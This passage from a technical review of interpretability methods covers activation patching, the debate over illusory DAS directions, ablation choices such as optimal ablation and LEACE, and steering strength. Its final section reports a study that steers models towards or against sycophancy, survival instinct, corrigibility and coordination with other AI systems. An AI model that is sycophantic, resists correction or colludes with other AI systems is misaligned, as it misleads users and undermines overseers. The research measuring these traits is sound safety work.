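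That figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this part to length 1. The rescaling removes the loss, although they claim it makes the loss larger. Along (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5 again. But the test still fails in this network, now because both the true neuron and the illusory direction pass. The row-space has only one dimension here, so the two have the same row-space part after rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the true neuron.

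The row-space in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so the two kinds of direction may differ there, but I would put more weight on the whole-layer patch because it doesn't depend on how one splits or scales a direction. However, it would not have exposed the illusion in the small network. The hidden layer as a whole does carry the input there, so patching all three neurons gives 5.

Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 effect is too weak to need explaining. They score a patch by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. The MLP direction scored 4.2%, which they read as a failure to find any structure. They correctly point out that the logit difference can halve without any meaningful change, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average logit difference is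 about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a fall of 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Several such components together could change the answer, as Makelov and colleagues argue.

Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and was not tested on others. Such a direction only has to produce the other prompt's answer, and many directions might do that while being unrelated to how the model recalls facts. The criticism does not apply to the name experiment, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

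### What each side means by an explanation

Wu and colleagues hold that an algorithm explains a network to the extent that interventions on matched parts of the two have matching results. If every intervention in some set matches, the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network under that set. This standard is testable and gives no special status to single neurons. But under it, they must also accept a route that only interventions activate, provided it behaves consistently. They acknowledge this, saying that well-supported cases of the supposed illusion would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

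It commits them as well to accepting more than one explanation of the same network. In the three-neuron example, one can describe the hidden space with new axes along

- (1, 1, 0)/√2, the illusory direction;
- (1, −1, 2)/√6, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output;
- (1, −1, −1)/√3, which affects the output but is 0 on every input.

Along these axes, the illusory direction carries x to the output and h₃ is the sum of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, so the two have exactly swapped roles. The network's outputs give no reason to prefer the original description, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels for this example are artificial.

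They want an explanation to describe the route that information takes in ordinary runs. To identify that route in GPT-2, they have to treat attention heads and MLPs as real units and rule out new axes that mix them. They defend this on the grounds that heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs, but admit that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation. They also have to reject the possibility that the MLP contains two real signals about name order that cancel each other. They argue that this is implausible because strong features that cancel almost perfectly should be rare, and it would be surprising if every idle MLP on the path contained a pair of them.

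Much of the dispute goes away once we specify what the patch is evidence for. Patching along the MLP direction is evidence that this direction can control GPT-2's output, but not that GPT-2 normally uses the MLP to tell Mary from John, even if explanation is defined to include latent structure.

### Directions trained to have a large effect

In the residual stream, the learned direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, but patching the whole activation lowered it by only 123.6%. This is odd because the direction is only part of the activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask whether such an excess comes from the network or from how researchers train the direction.

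Let Δ be the difference between the two natural states and w the gradient of the output measure, that is, the direction in which the output rises fastest. For small changes, patching along a direction d̂ has the effect

e(d̂) ≈ (w·d̂)(d̂·Δ)

and patching the whole state has the effect w·Δ. If one divides the space into directions at right angles, their separate effects add up to that of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back.

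The formula is exact for the three-neuron network because that network is linear. When 5 replaces 1, patching the illusory direction raises the output by 4, patching the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching h₃ raises it by 4. These effects add up to 4, which equals the effect of patching the whole state.

The largest possible effect of a single direction is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between w and Δ. In the three-neuron network this comes to about 8.3, so the best direction would turn an output of 1 into 9.3, although the other input only ever produces 5. A training procedure that rewards larger outputs would pick this direction over h₃. When w and Δ are at right angles, the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction still does. It then has the form of the illusory direction, with one disconnected component and one dormant component.

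Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks, including grammatical agreement, sentiment and facts about cities, in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained single directions with DAS at the readout, the last token's final state before the model computes its output. Patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, and they call this effect T.

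The runs started from the same random directions and differed only in the training loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as the probability of the other input's answer rises, until that probability reaches 1. With cross-entropy, the learned effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. With a squared error that penalises any departure from T, the learned effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%.

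Several of the agreement tasks change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". This extra difference may pull the output back and make the reference from whole-state patching too low. When the researchers rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed, cross-entropy still exceeded T in all 84 combinations.

Patching the whole state at one place inside the network usually produces only part of T, so the researchers measured the patch's effect separately for each combination of layer and sentence region. They did this in the six smallest models, at 18,221 places that the difference between the inputs reaches. The direction trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them, about 90%.

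In one example, Tanyel and Ayvaz gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a film review containing the words "I cherished it". Patching the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the verdict by 0.09 T, while patching only the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T. When they repeated the learned patch but kept all later attention patterns as they had been without it, the effect fell to 0.09 T. The learned direction had worked mainly by changing where later tokens attended, which the natural state at the verb does much less.

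At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output although the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when combined with another region of the same layer. These cases look like what Grant and colleagues call pernicious divergence. Most of the effects are small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T, but a map of learned effects would still mark these places as involved in the task.

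When the researchers set the effect of the whole state in each place as the target for the squared error, the learned effects came out close to it, so the size of a learned effect largely reflects the chosen target. Ranking methods by effect size has the same problem. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts this way, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Subtracting each method's score on a task with arbitrary labels removes this advantage in all but the two smallest of the nine models.

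Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of every learned intervention next to the effect of intervening on the whole state at the same site. This comparison needs no training and only a few extra runs, but it measures only the size of an effect, not its mechanism. It would miss the illusory direction in the three-neuron network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole state. It would also flag the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, although Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses that direction.

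Difference-of-means vectors, which researchers compute without optimising for any effect, mostly avoid the inflation. Outside the name task, patching along them had, in total, 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state. But all these experiments swap natural values between runs, so they don't measure the effect of adding such a vector at a strength the researcher chooses.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

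DAS can only rotate the activation space, so each variable it finds occupies a flat subspace. A model might store a variable in a curved or tangled way, and one could look for it with a more flexible alignment map, meaning an invertible function that takes the place of the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on this function, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

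- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer gives different inputs different states, so that no information about the input is lost;
- at every layer, some state exists that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room, in the right order, to assign separate parts to the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption if their numbers have unlimited precision. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token in their vocabulary.

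The map is like a very large lookup table. Each input has its own state, so the map can identify the input from its state, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map only has to send the new combination to a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map therefore computes the algorithm, and the network only needs to have states that produce the required outputs.

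The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps for the name task, using an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map made of eight neural network layers, the algorithm reached almost perfect interchange accuracy on held-out examples, even in models with random weights. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can do the task, because models with random weights cannot.

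In a small network trained to compare pairs of vectors, however, one of the three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map tested, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. After further experiments, Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of the map they used.

Rotations gave more informative results on the name task. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But rotations would miss a variable that the model does not store in a flat subspace. More flexible maps could find it, but their results are harder to interpret. The eight-layer map, for example, fitted the same model almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the first 3,000 or so steps, before the model had begun to learn the task. Sutter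 and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be.

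## What an ablation removes and what it adds

Ablation looks simpler than patching or steering, because the researcher only takes something out. But the later layers still read a number in the place of whatever is gone, so every ablation also writes a value. For a direction v̂, we can write this as

h' = h − (h·v̂)v̂ + c·v̂

where c is the value written. Directional ablation as introduced at the start uses c = 0.

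Zero is a neutral value only if the projections centre on zero, and training does not guarantee that. Suppose that on ordinary text the projection h·v̂ has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. Setting it to 0 moves a typical state eight standard deviations from the mean, to a value that text would almost never produce, while setting it to 8 keeps the state in the middle of the normal range. Both ablations remove the same information, because the projection no longer varies with the text. If the model breaks only when the projection is set to 0, the missing information cannot be the cause.

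Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, built a toy network in which the value an ablation writes is visible. The network encodes each colour as a point on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin, in four dimensions, and decodes the point back into a colour. Training placed red near (1, 0, 0, 0). Removing the component along the first axis sends that point to the origin, which no colour occupies, and the decoder turns reds into dark grey. Lime and purple were not harmed. Pure red with its red channel set to zero would be black, so the grey isn't simply what remains of the input. Fraser and Wielopolski expected something like this, because off the sphere the decoder has to rely on its biases, the constants it adds to any input.

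### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

An imaginary translation model makes the differences easy to calculate. It reads an English noun and chooses between the French articles "la" and "le". One direction carries the noun's French gender, and the projection onto it is 7 for masculine nouns and 9 for feminine ones. The two genders are equally common, so the mean projection is 8 and the standard deviation is 1. A later layer sets the score of "la" minus the score of "le" to 2(a − 8), where a is the projection. The intact model therefore gives the right article a probability of 0.88.

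The last column of the table gives the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original probabilities p and the altered ones q. The divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over the possible outputs. It is 0 when the probabilities are unchanged, and it grows when the altered model gives little probability to outputs that were likely under the original.

| Ablation | Value written | Question it answers | KL divergence |
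|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if this signal disappears, including its usual level? | 7.63 |
| Mean | the average, 8 | What happens if the signal stays at its usual level? | 0.33 |
| Resample | the value from a random other noun, 7 or 9 | What happens if the signal belongs to another input? | 0.76 |
| Optimal | the constant that does least harm, here also 8 | How well could the model do without the signal's information? | 0.33 |

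After zero ablation, the model predicts "le" with near certainty for every noun. After mean ablation, it gives each article a probability of one half. Resampling has no effect when the other noun has the same gender, but otherwise it makes the model give the wrong article a high probability. None of the four ablations leaves the model with information about the noun's gender, so the difference between 0.33 and 7.63 comes entirely from the value that replaces the original.

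Zeroing a component's output is equivalent to deleting the component, because components add their outputs to the residual stream, as García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the component with a constant bias. Someone who wants a smaller model can use either ablation to measure how much performance the change would lose. But zeroing removes too much to show what information a component carries. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper uses zeroing because, in a pilot, mean ablation barely separated the groups of heads being compared. It therefore claims only that a head is necessary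 under complete removal.

Replacing a projection with its mean can also give misleading results. No noun in the example has the mean projection of 8. This doesn't distort the result there because the later layer responds linearly, but a neuron that fires only near 8, perhaps for words that take either article, would fire for every noun after the ablation. The mean also depends on which texts are averaged. An average over French nouns still encodes that the word is a noun, so ablating to that average can't test whether the model needs this information.

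Resampling replaces an activation with its value from another input, but that value may contradict the rest of the model's state. Counterfactual ablation reduces the conflict by taking the value from a closely matched prompt, as in the patching experiments with swapped names. But the matched prompt shares much with the original, so the replacement can contain information the ablation was meant to remove.

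### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt a model. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers use. Spoofing inserts misleading information. This can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with information from other components and put the model in a state it was not trained to handle.

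When resampling writes 7 for a feminine noun, the model loses the correct gender and also receives the wrong one. Li and Janson describe an extreme case in which a model gives a different answer a probability of 1 on each of two inputs and depends on one component to tell them apart. Without that information, it should give each answer a probability of one half, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the KL divergence is infinite.

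Spoofing and being off-distribution are separate problems. The value 7 is natural, but it still gives the later layers wrong information about a feminine noun. An unnatural value doesn't spoof the model if the later layers process it as they would the original, which Grant and colleagues call harmless divergence. Li and Janson also argue that strictly requiring natural states would rule out almost every ablation, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine each neuron's value almost completely.

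Their aim is to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Let M(X) be the original model's output on input X, M_A(X, a) its output with component A set to a, D the task's distribution of inputs, and L a loss such as the KL divergence. Optimal ablation sets the component to

a* = argmin_a E_{X∼D} L(M_A(X, a), M(X))

The expected loss at a* is the component's measured importance. No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower expected loss. Zero and mean ablation each replace the component's output with a constant, and a* is the best constant. Resampling draws its value at random, so its expected loss is an average over constants and cannot be lower than the loss at the best one. Since a* also gives the model no information about the input, any loss above this minimum must come from spoofing. No closed-form formula exists for a*, so Li and Janson start from the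 mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on the indirect object task with Mary and John. Their counterfactual prompts replace the names with random ones. The third column gives the median component's importance under optimal ablation as a percentage of its importance under each method.

| Ablation | Average importance | Optimal as share of it (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
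|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the importance measured by zeroing disappeared, as did 67% of that measured by mean ablation and 82% of that measured by resampling. The ranking of components also changed. The zeroing ranking agrees only moderately with the counterfactual one, so researchers can't rely on zeroing to find the most important heads.

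The choice of ablation also affects which circuits look complete. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how closely what remains reproduces the full model. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, automated searches found circuits that were smaller than the one earlier researchers had worked out by hand for this task and had 84–85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing by the ablated components had made the manual circuit look worse than it was.

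They found a similar effect for facts. Causal tracing corrupts the words that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restores one part of the network at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability returns. The usual corruption adds random noise, which leaves some information about the subject in place. In GPT2-XL, optimal ablation of the subject showed a more concentrated effect than noise did. The best group of five attention layers at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability after optimal ablation, compared with 20.2% after noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% after optimal ablation, compared with 7.0% after noise.

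A low score under optimal ablation shows that a component's variation across the task's prompts matters little, but the component may still contribute to the task. For example, if a head signals on every prompt that the answer is a name, the constant that replaces its output can provide the same signal. Training the constant can also activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because training favors any constant that helps restore the answer, whatever pathway it works through. Li and Janson acknowledge this, but think models are unlikely to have many spare mechanisms for a complex task. Some spoofing may also remain, because if a component always carries exact information, there may be no value that later layers treat as "unknown".

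Training a network with dropout, which zeroes random activations, can make later layers treat 0 as a missing signal. But retraining changes the model the researcher wanted to explain, and dropout encourages several components to do the same job.

### How much the written value matters in later work

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation for finding circuits, but computes the constant for each component in advance. Li and Janson trained the constants together with the circuit, because the best value for one component depends on which others are ablated. The benchmark's constants may therefore be further from the best values when many components are ablated at once.

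Circuits that depend on one choice of replacement value are a recurring finding. The main tests in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) ablate the connections outside a circuit by replacing their activations with those from a corrupted prompt. When the researchers used mean activations instead, circuits for a task on program documentation scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third. They suggest that results become more sensitive to the replacement value as more connections are ablated.

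In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on one band of inputs had a small but significant advantage on that band in every model under resample ablation. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. The researchers conclude that it came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. The zero-ablation result adds little support, because accuracy in the larger models fell to 0.02 or less, which would make a real advantage hard to see. The mean-ablation result is better evidence, since the circuits' accuracy stayed between 0.14 and 0.68.

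High performance after zeroing can also mislead. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a model kept much of its accuracy when the attention heads outside one group were zeroed, yet zeroing that group did much less harm than zeroing the proposed circuit. The researchers suggest that redundancy may explain such results, or that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference.

### Necessary circuits that are not specific

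Choosing a better replacement value reduces spoofing, but a component may still matter to a task only because it matters to everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They estimated each unit's effect from gradients with two methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP), and selected the top 10% of units for each example. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of its 1,000 training examples.

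They then zeroed the whole circuit and measured two quantities on new examples:

- necessity: the extra accuracy lost compared with zeroing a random set of equal size, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy;
- specificity gap: the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is zeroed, minus the average loss when the other five tasks' circuits are, in percentage points.

They also repeated the experiment with mean ablation, replacing the ablated activations with their averages at each token position over corrupted prompts for the task. The averages below include both sets of results.

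| Units and method | Necessity: zero | Necessity: mean | Gap: zero | Gap: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

In the first row, zeroing another task's circuit did almost as much harm as zeroing the task's own circuit, so the result is little evidence of how the model does any one task. The result still meets the usual standard for success, because zeroing the task's own circuit did far more harm than zeroing random units. The circuits of different tasks share most of their units, and many of those are MLPs. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for a single addition problem contains on average 23.7 of the model's 26 MLPs, so zeroing it leaves almost no working MLPs, and the model will fail at most tasks.

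This also makes the necessity score for that model less reliable. The random control is supposed to have the same mix of heads and MLPs as the circuit, but hardly any MLPs remain outside it. The score may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLPs and removing attention heads.

Zeroing the components found in only one of two tasks' circuits generally hurt the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was addition, where zeroing these components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

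Neuron circuits were specific, but the same neurons seldom recurred across examples. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 3.9% of an individual example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for circuits of heads and MLPs. On the name task, zeroing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B may explain this. Zeroing the 256 features shared across examples did not change accuracy, while zeroing each example's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples.

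Replacing zeros with means changed none of the main findings. For heads and MLPs, the losses under the two ablations were correlated at 0.97. Necessity changed most for the RelP neuron circuits of two Llama models, falling from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. The specificity result therefore does not depend on an odd property of zero. But the agreement doesn't prove that deletion caused the losses, since mean ablation can spoof too. In Li and Janson's experiment, it made the median component appear three times as important as optimal ablation did. Li and Subramani did not repeat their tests with resample or optimal ablation.

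They note that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions. Removing one direction from an MLP's output leaves the rest of the output intact, so general damage is less likely. It is still possible, because the direction may carry something that many tasks need.

### Why subtraction is not removal

Steering with a negative strength subtracts the same amount from every activation, however much of the concept is there, so it isn't equivalent to removing the concept. Suppose neutral text, such as a train timetable, has an average projection of 8 on a sentiment direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and a glowing review has a projection of 12. Subtracting 4 would bring the review to the neutral average but would move a typical timetable to 4, four standard deviations below that average.

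| Operation | Glowing review | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 |
| Subtract 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to 8 | 8 | 8 |

Subtracting 4 makes the review neutral, as intended. The timetable had no sentiment to remove, so the same operation pushes it four standard deviations below its baseline. If gloomy reviews have projections that low, the model may now process the timetable as a complaint. If no text does, the model is in an abnormal state and could behave unpredictably.

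A change in the model's behaviour on the timetable would therefore not show that the model had been using sentiment there. Measuring the timetable's projection before intervening would show that it was already at its baseline. Setting the projection to 8 is a useful comparison because it removes the review's sentiment but barely changes the timetable's projection. If subtraction affects the model's behaviour on the timetable and setting the projection to 8 does not, the effect comes from the new state that subtraction created.

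The right replacement value for the projection depends on what the experiment is meant to test. In a dataset with equal numbers of glowing reviews and timetables, the mean projection is 10, which neither kind of text produces. Setting every projection to 10 tests how the model behaves when this direction no longer distinguishes the two. An experimenter who wants to test how it behaves when the direction indicates neutral text would use 8 instead.

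### Affine erasure

A simple way to respect a non-zero mean is to remove only the deviation from it:

h' = h − ((h − μ)·v̂)v̂

where μ is the mean activation. With μ = (8, 3), v̂ = (1, 0) and h = (9, 4), this gives (8, 4), whereas plain directional ablation gives (0, 4). The operation is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Li and Janson use this form when they remove directions to test how faithfully their method reads a model's predictions from its middle layers.

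LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose and colleagues, also takes into account how the concept overlaps with other information. As Li and Janson describe its goal, the erased activations should be uncorrelated with the concept and as close as possible to the originals, measured by average squared distance. For a concept with a single numerical label, such as +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, the solution is

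h' = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d]·d

Here d is the covariance between the activations and the label, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which this form assumes is invertible. With two classes, d points along the difference between their means. The numerator, dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), is a linear regression's estimate of the label, minus the label's average. The ablation leaves an activation at μ unchanged. It also leaves the average of all activations unchanged, whereas subtractive steering shifts that average by the full amount it subtracts.

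An example shows what the covariance matrix contributes. Let the activation of a French noun be (8 + g + n, n), where g is +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, n is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and all four combinations are equally common. Then μ = (8, 0), d = (1, 0), and the bracket in the formula is (h₁ − 8) − h₂, which equals g. A feminine plural noun starts at (10, 1).

- Plain directional ablation gives (0, 1).
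- Setting the first coordinate to its mean gives (8, 1), which removes the gender but also the trace of the plural in that coordinate.
- LEACE gives (9, 1), which removes the gender alone.

LEACE moves every noun by a distance of 1, for an average squared distance of 1. Setting the coordinate to its mean moves half the nouns by 2 and leaves the rest in place, for an average squared distance of 2.

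After this erasure the two genders have the same mean activation, so no linear probe can predict gender from the activations with lower squared error than a constant guess. But later layers can compute nonlinear functions, and could still distinguish the genders if, for example, feminine nouns varied more widely around the shared mean than masculine ones. If the model still gets the grammar right after LEACE, it may be using gender information that remains in the erased activations, or later parts of the model may have made up for the loss (self-repair). If the grammar fails, the result is easier to interpret than after zeroing, because LEACE changes the activations much less.

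Moving activations a small distance can still have a large side effect. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to replace an activation with when the rest of the model is linear and the loss is squared error, but it can be arbitrarily bad when the rest is nonlinear. LEACE likewise minimises the distance between the original and edited activations, regardless of how strongly later layers respond to the change.

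## Steering strength and side effects

Steering can push an activation any distance, so a researcher who tries many strengths may find one that changes the behaviour as hoped. To judge the result, readers need to know how strong the push was and what else it changed.

### Relative steering strength

The coefficient α does not measure how hard a push is. The activation moves by |α| times the length of v, and neither steering vectors nor activations have a standard length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore measures strength relative to the activations:

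η = ‖αv‖ / mean ‖h‖

The relative strength η is the distance that steering moves an activation, divided by the mean length of unsteered activations at the steered layer. Suppose v has length 2 and α is 3, so that steering moves every activation by 6. At a layer where activations have an average length of 12, η is 6/12 = 0.5. At a layer where the average is 60, η is 6/60 = 0.1. Average lengths also differ between models, so α = 3 can be a strong intervention in one model and a weak one in another.

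The ratio η also determines how much normalisation shrinks the rest of a steered activation. If v is at right angles to an activation of average length, normalisation multiplies the rest by 1/√(1 + η²). The rest keeps 98% of its size at η = 0.2, 71% at η = 1 and 32% at η = 3.

Papers also define the coefficient differently. Raj rescales all the vectors at a layer to the same length before applying α. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the steering factor by the concept's largest activation on the evaluation data. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, scale a plain difference of means. They found that vectors built from more examples tolerated larger coefficients before text quality collapsed, but also that the difference between positive and negative examples shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the vectors were shorter, some of the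 extra tolerance may only mean that they needed a larger coefficient to change the activations by the same amount.

A push with a small η can still produce an unnatural state, because η compares the push with the activation's whole length, much of which may be the same for every text. In the earlier example, the projection has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. A push of 5 moves it five standard deviations, but if the activation has a length of 100, η is only 0.05. Comparing the push with the natural change, as Shih and colleagues did, would reveal the problem.

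### From no effect to broken text

In the usual account, increasing the steering strength changes nothing at first, then produces the intended effect, and finally makes the text incoherent. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) give an example from Llama 3.1 8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They gave the model the prompt "My favorite drink is" and steered it with a sparse autoencoder feature (an entry in the autoencoder's dictionary) from layer 15, which another model had labelled "references to the effects of coffee on health".

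| Steering factor | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | a margarita |
| 5 | coffee |
| 6 | hot tea, and coffee only afterwards |
| 8 | hot tea, and coffee only afterwards, with faulty syntax |

Ronge and colleagues regard the switch to tea as a first sign of breakdown and conclude that a factor of 8 breaks the output. But the example uses one prompt and one continuation per factor, and the model sampled its words with some randomness, so the switch to tea could also be due to chance.

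The useful range of steering factors differs between features. With a tennis feature, a factor of 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and a factor of 2 changed it to tennis. With some coffee features in layer 18, the model still produced fluent text about coffee at a factor of 10. Ronge and colleagues also report that steering tends to cause chaos in early layers and have little influence in late ones. If activations have larger norms in later layers, the same factor changes them proportionally less, which may partly explain this pattern.

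Bas and Novak measured the pattern on a larger scale, steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours ranged from double spacing to personality traits and impersonations of Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 gave each response separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The trait score rose at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting ones, benefited from stronger steering.

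These curves do not fit the three-stage account very well. On average, text quality was already falling while the trait was still rising, so the effect always came with some loss of quality. Over all trials, steered responses had a mean coherence of 49.3 and a mean relevance of 44.0, compared with about 88 and 80 when Bas and Novak asked for the trait in the prompt instead. The steering averages seem to include the strongest coefficients, which makes steering look worse than it would at a well-chosen strength.

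### A budget for lost capability

Raj asks how far one can steer a model before it loses an unacceptable amount of ability. The study uses CAA vectors for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. It tests each behaviour in four models, which are versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

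1. Build a steering vector at every layer from one set of questions.
2. On a second set, find the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, without looking at capabilities.
3. At that layer, try coefficients between −2 and 2 and measure accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a text).
4. Rule out any coefficient that might cost more than the budget, which is 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy. From the rest, including zero, take the one with the largest effect on the behaviour.
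5. Freeze this setting, and test it on new questions about the behaviour and new questions from the benchmarks.

A coefficient passes step 4 if, on each of the three benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy excludes any drop larger than the budget. Freezing the setting prevents a researcher from adjusting it until the test happens to come out well.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 settings for each budget. A setting with a non-zero coefficient survives if, on the new questions, it still changes the behaviour and keeps the loss of accuracy within the limit.

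| Budget | Non-zero settings | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The effects on behaviour were stable between the selection data and the test. Over the 109 distinct settings in the study, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 in the selection data and 0.124 in the test. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit on lost accuracy. Random and mislabelled vectors had almost no effect.

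The 15 settings that failed at the 1-point budget did not necessarily cause real harm. Suppose steering changes 4% of a model's answers, half for the better, so the true loss is zero. With 1,500 questions, the size of the new MMLU and HellaSwag samples, the 95% interval extends about 1 point either way. Its lower end is then near −1, so the setting fails about half the time on one benchmark alone. Raj acknowledges that the result at this budget may partly reflect such conservative bounds.

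The three shares also have different denominators. At 1 point, Raj's procedure applied no steering in 32 of the 56 cases, so only 16% of all combinations had a usable setting that survived. At 3 points, the figure was 71%, with 12 of 14 settings surviving in Qwen2.5 and 8 of 14 in Mistral.

### Losses outside the protected tests

Raj then tested the settings from the 3-point budget on tasks not used to choose them. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, but the test had only 64 questions, and the confidence interval included zero for 42 of the 56 settings. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 6.63% on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopaedia text. The increase tended to be greater at higher η, with a rank correlation of 0.819.

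These averages include the 15 settings that had already failed on new questions, so some of the loss may come from them. Still, a loss of 10 points is more than three times the limit. A possible reason is that all three protected benchmarks are multiple choice, whereas a word problem requires a written solution in which one mistake can make the answer wrong.

Raj also had the models write free responses to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not told which responses were steered, scored them from 0 to 4. As expected, the mean sycophancy score fell from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when Raj steered against sycophancy, and rose to 2.77 when Raj steered towards it. Steering towards refusal did not raise the refusal score, which was 2.51 compared with 2.62 without steering.

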